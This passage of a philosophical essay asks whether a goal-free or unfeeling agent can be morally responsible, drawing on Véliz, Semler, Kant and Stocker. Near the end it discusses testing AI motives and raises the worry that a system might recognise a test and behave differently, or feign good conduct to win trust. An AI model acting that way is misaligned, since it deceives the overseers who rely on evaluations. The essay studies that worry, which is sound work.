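None of these people lacks goals. Blair's offenders were charged with killing someone, and people rarely kill without a purpose. The prisoners in both studies presumably wanted to get out, or at least to have something to do. Damasio's well-known patient EVR could spend hours comparing the menus and seating plans of different restaurants. He had trouble choosing one, but he still wanted to eat. The brain-injured woman who sits in her chair until her son asks her to lay the table is closer to an agent without goals, though she may still want to please him.

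This limits what we can learn from the studies. We can blame a psychopath who robs someone for what he was willing to do to get the money, but we can't blame the agent in this way because it has no goals. The studies do help with the narrower question of whether someone can understand morality without the usual fear and concern, and the better evidence suggests that they might.

### Moral zombies

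Véliz doubts that any understanding is possible without feeling. In philosophy, a *zombie* is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one, but has no conscious experience. Her *moral zombies* give to charity and insult people just as we do, but they don't feel pleasure when they help people or guilt when they hurt them. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of what they do, and that neither algorithms nor moral zombies could be moral agents.

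Véliz argues that a being must be able to value things to act for moral reasons, and that "entities that do not feel cannot value". Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved because the woman was in pain. Similarly, a robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but it doesn't know what aching arms feel like, and Véliz says it is only following an instruction.

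Véliz adds that a set of instructions can only approximate morality. A programmer who wants an algorithm not to hurt people might tell it not to make them cry, but then it would not vaccinate babies. Even with an exception for vaccination, it would get the next unusual case wrong. Véliz also worries that if we blame algorithms, the people who design and use them will escape blame.

Her practical worry is reasonable, and it gives us a reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it doesn't show that a zombie could never deserve blame. Two people can both be to blame for the same death. The pond example also includes no designer who could avoid blame by shifting it to the agent.

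Semler replies by taking the main capacities that moral agency requires and asking whether each really needs consciousness. She finds four:

- *Action.* A desire can lead to action without any feeling, as when a teacher wants a marker to write on the whiteboard.
- *Moral concepts.* An agent that has never felt pain can know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing it is bad. When we think about someone else's pain, we also have to think about it from the outside.
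- *Responsiveness to moral reasons.* An agent has to notice what matters, treat it as a reason and adjust its behaviour accordingly. For example, an agent dividing money between two people should change its decision if it learns that one of them stole from the other.
- *Moral understanding.* An agent that understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in its own words and apply it to new cases. These abilities involve reasoning, and none of them requires the agent to feel anything.

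Véliz accepts that nobody has to have felt every kind of pain. People who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, as long as they know what some pain is like. Semler answers that a little experience may not help much. A woman who has only been mildly sad may badly misunderstand severe depression if she relies on her own sadness, and she would learn more by listening to someone who is severely depressed. We also believe it is wrong to hurt an octopus, even though we have no idea what its pain feels like.

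These are good examples, though everyone in them has felt something. Semler admits that nobody has ever met an agent that understands morality without being conscious, so her case is partly speculative. She also admits that people who treat emotions as part of responsibility, as Strawson and Shoemaker do, won't accept it. At the least, Véliz now has to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why a little experience of it would be.

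Unlike the agent at the pond, however, Semler's unfeeling agent still has desires. It picks up the phone because it wants to talk to a friend, and helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right. She suggests that it might have more desires about other people than about itself, since it gets no pleasure from satisfying its own. If she is right, an agent can be responsible without feelings, but she hasn't shown that it can be responsible without goals.

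Shoemaker, quoted by Véliz, says that the choices of a person who couldn't care would be "flat and without salience", with every option on an equal footing. That description fits the goal-free agent better than Semler's robot. But the examiner who doesn't care whether a stranger passes can still tell a right answer from a wrong one. If the agent can likewise judge that rescuing the child is better than standing still, its options aren't on an equal footing, even if it feels nothing about them.

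Semler's account fits the agent more easily if it rescues the child than if it doesn't. When it wades in, it wants to save her, and it acts on that desire and on its belief that she is in danger. If it stays on the bank, no desire explains why. We can still say that it had the capacity to respond and didn't use it, but that is a weaker reason to blame it than we have with most people.

| | Has goals? | Can suffer? | Understands moral reasons? |
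|---|---|---|---|
| Child soldier | Yes | Yes | Not fully |
| Company | Yes | Only its members can | Through its members |
| Psychopathic offender | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Patient with prefrontal damage | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Semler's unfeeling agent | Yes | No | Yes, if she is right |
| Goal-free agent at the pond | No | Perhaps not | Yes, by assumption |

### Acting from duty

If the agent saves the child, we need to know whether it deserves credit. It might have acted from duty, or it might only have produced the result that duty required, as a fallen branch would if the child caught hold of it.

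Kant explains this difference in the *Groundwork* with a philanthropist who enjoys making other people happy. His help is right and kind, but Kant denies that it has any special moral worth, because he is doing what he likes. Kant then supposes that the man's own sorrows have left him with no sympathy for others, though he is still able to help people in trouble. If he then helps them only because it is his duty, Kant says that his action has genuine moral worth for the first time.

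Many readers find this chilling. In *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976), Michael Stocker imagines a hospital patient who is delighted by a friend's visit until he learns that the friend came only out of duty. The patient has a right to feel disappointed, because he wanted a friend. The child in the pond has less reason to mind why her rescuer came, because she wants to get out of the water.

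The agent resembles the philanthropist after he has lost his sympathy, except that it has no grief to overcome. More importantly, an agent without sympathy doesn't necessarily act from duty. A swimming-pool alarm that lowers a net when it detects splashing lacks sympathy but doesn't act from duty. We need some positive evidence that the agent acted because it ought to.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar look for this sign by asking whether an agent would keep to its principles even against its own interests. They point out that Kant thought we could never be certain of anyone's motives, including our own, so we can't fairly demand certainty about a machine's. But researchers could simulate a vote and check whether an AI system applies the same principles of justice when it is in the minority as when it is in the majority. They could repeat this thousands of times, which nobody can do with a person.

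The agent at the pond passes such tests too easily, because it has no interests of its own. A better test is to change the facts that gave it a reason to wade in. Suppose the thing in the water is a log in a red coat, or the child is an excellent swimmer playing a game, or her father has nearly reached her and anyone else would get in his way. An agent that acts from duty should stay on the bank in each case. If it wades in after the log, it was probably only responding to something red in the water. Semler's example of dividing the money works the same way, because an agent that ignored the theft wouldn't be responding to what made its first decision fair.

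No number of these cases would be conclusive. The programmer's rule about crying would pass every test until someone tested it on vaccination, and a more complicated rule would take longer to fail. But each new kind of case rules out some of the simpler explanations, and we come to trust people in the same way.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also warn that a sophisticated system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. They suggest that looking inside the system could help. Researchers can already alter some of a language model's internal representations to see which premises its conclusion really depended on, though this research is at an early stage.

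A goal-free agent would have no motive to behave well for show, since it doesn't want anyone's approval. But the villagers couldn't rely on this unless they already knew the agent was goal-free. While they were watching, an agent that secretly wanted their trust would also leave the log alone and pull the child out.
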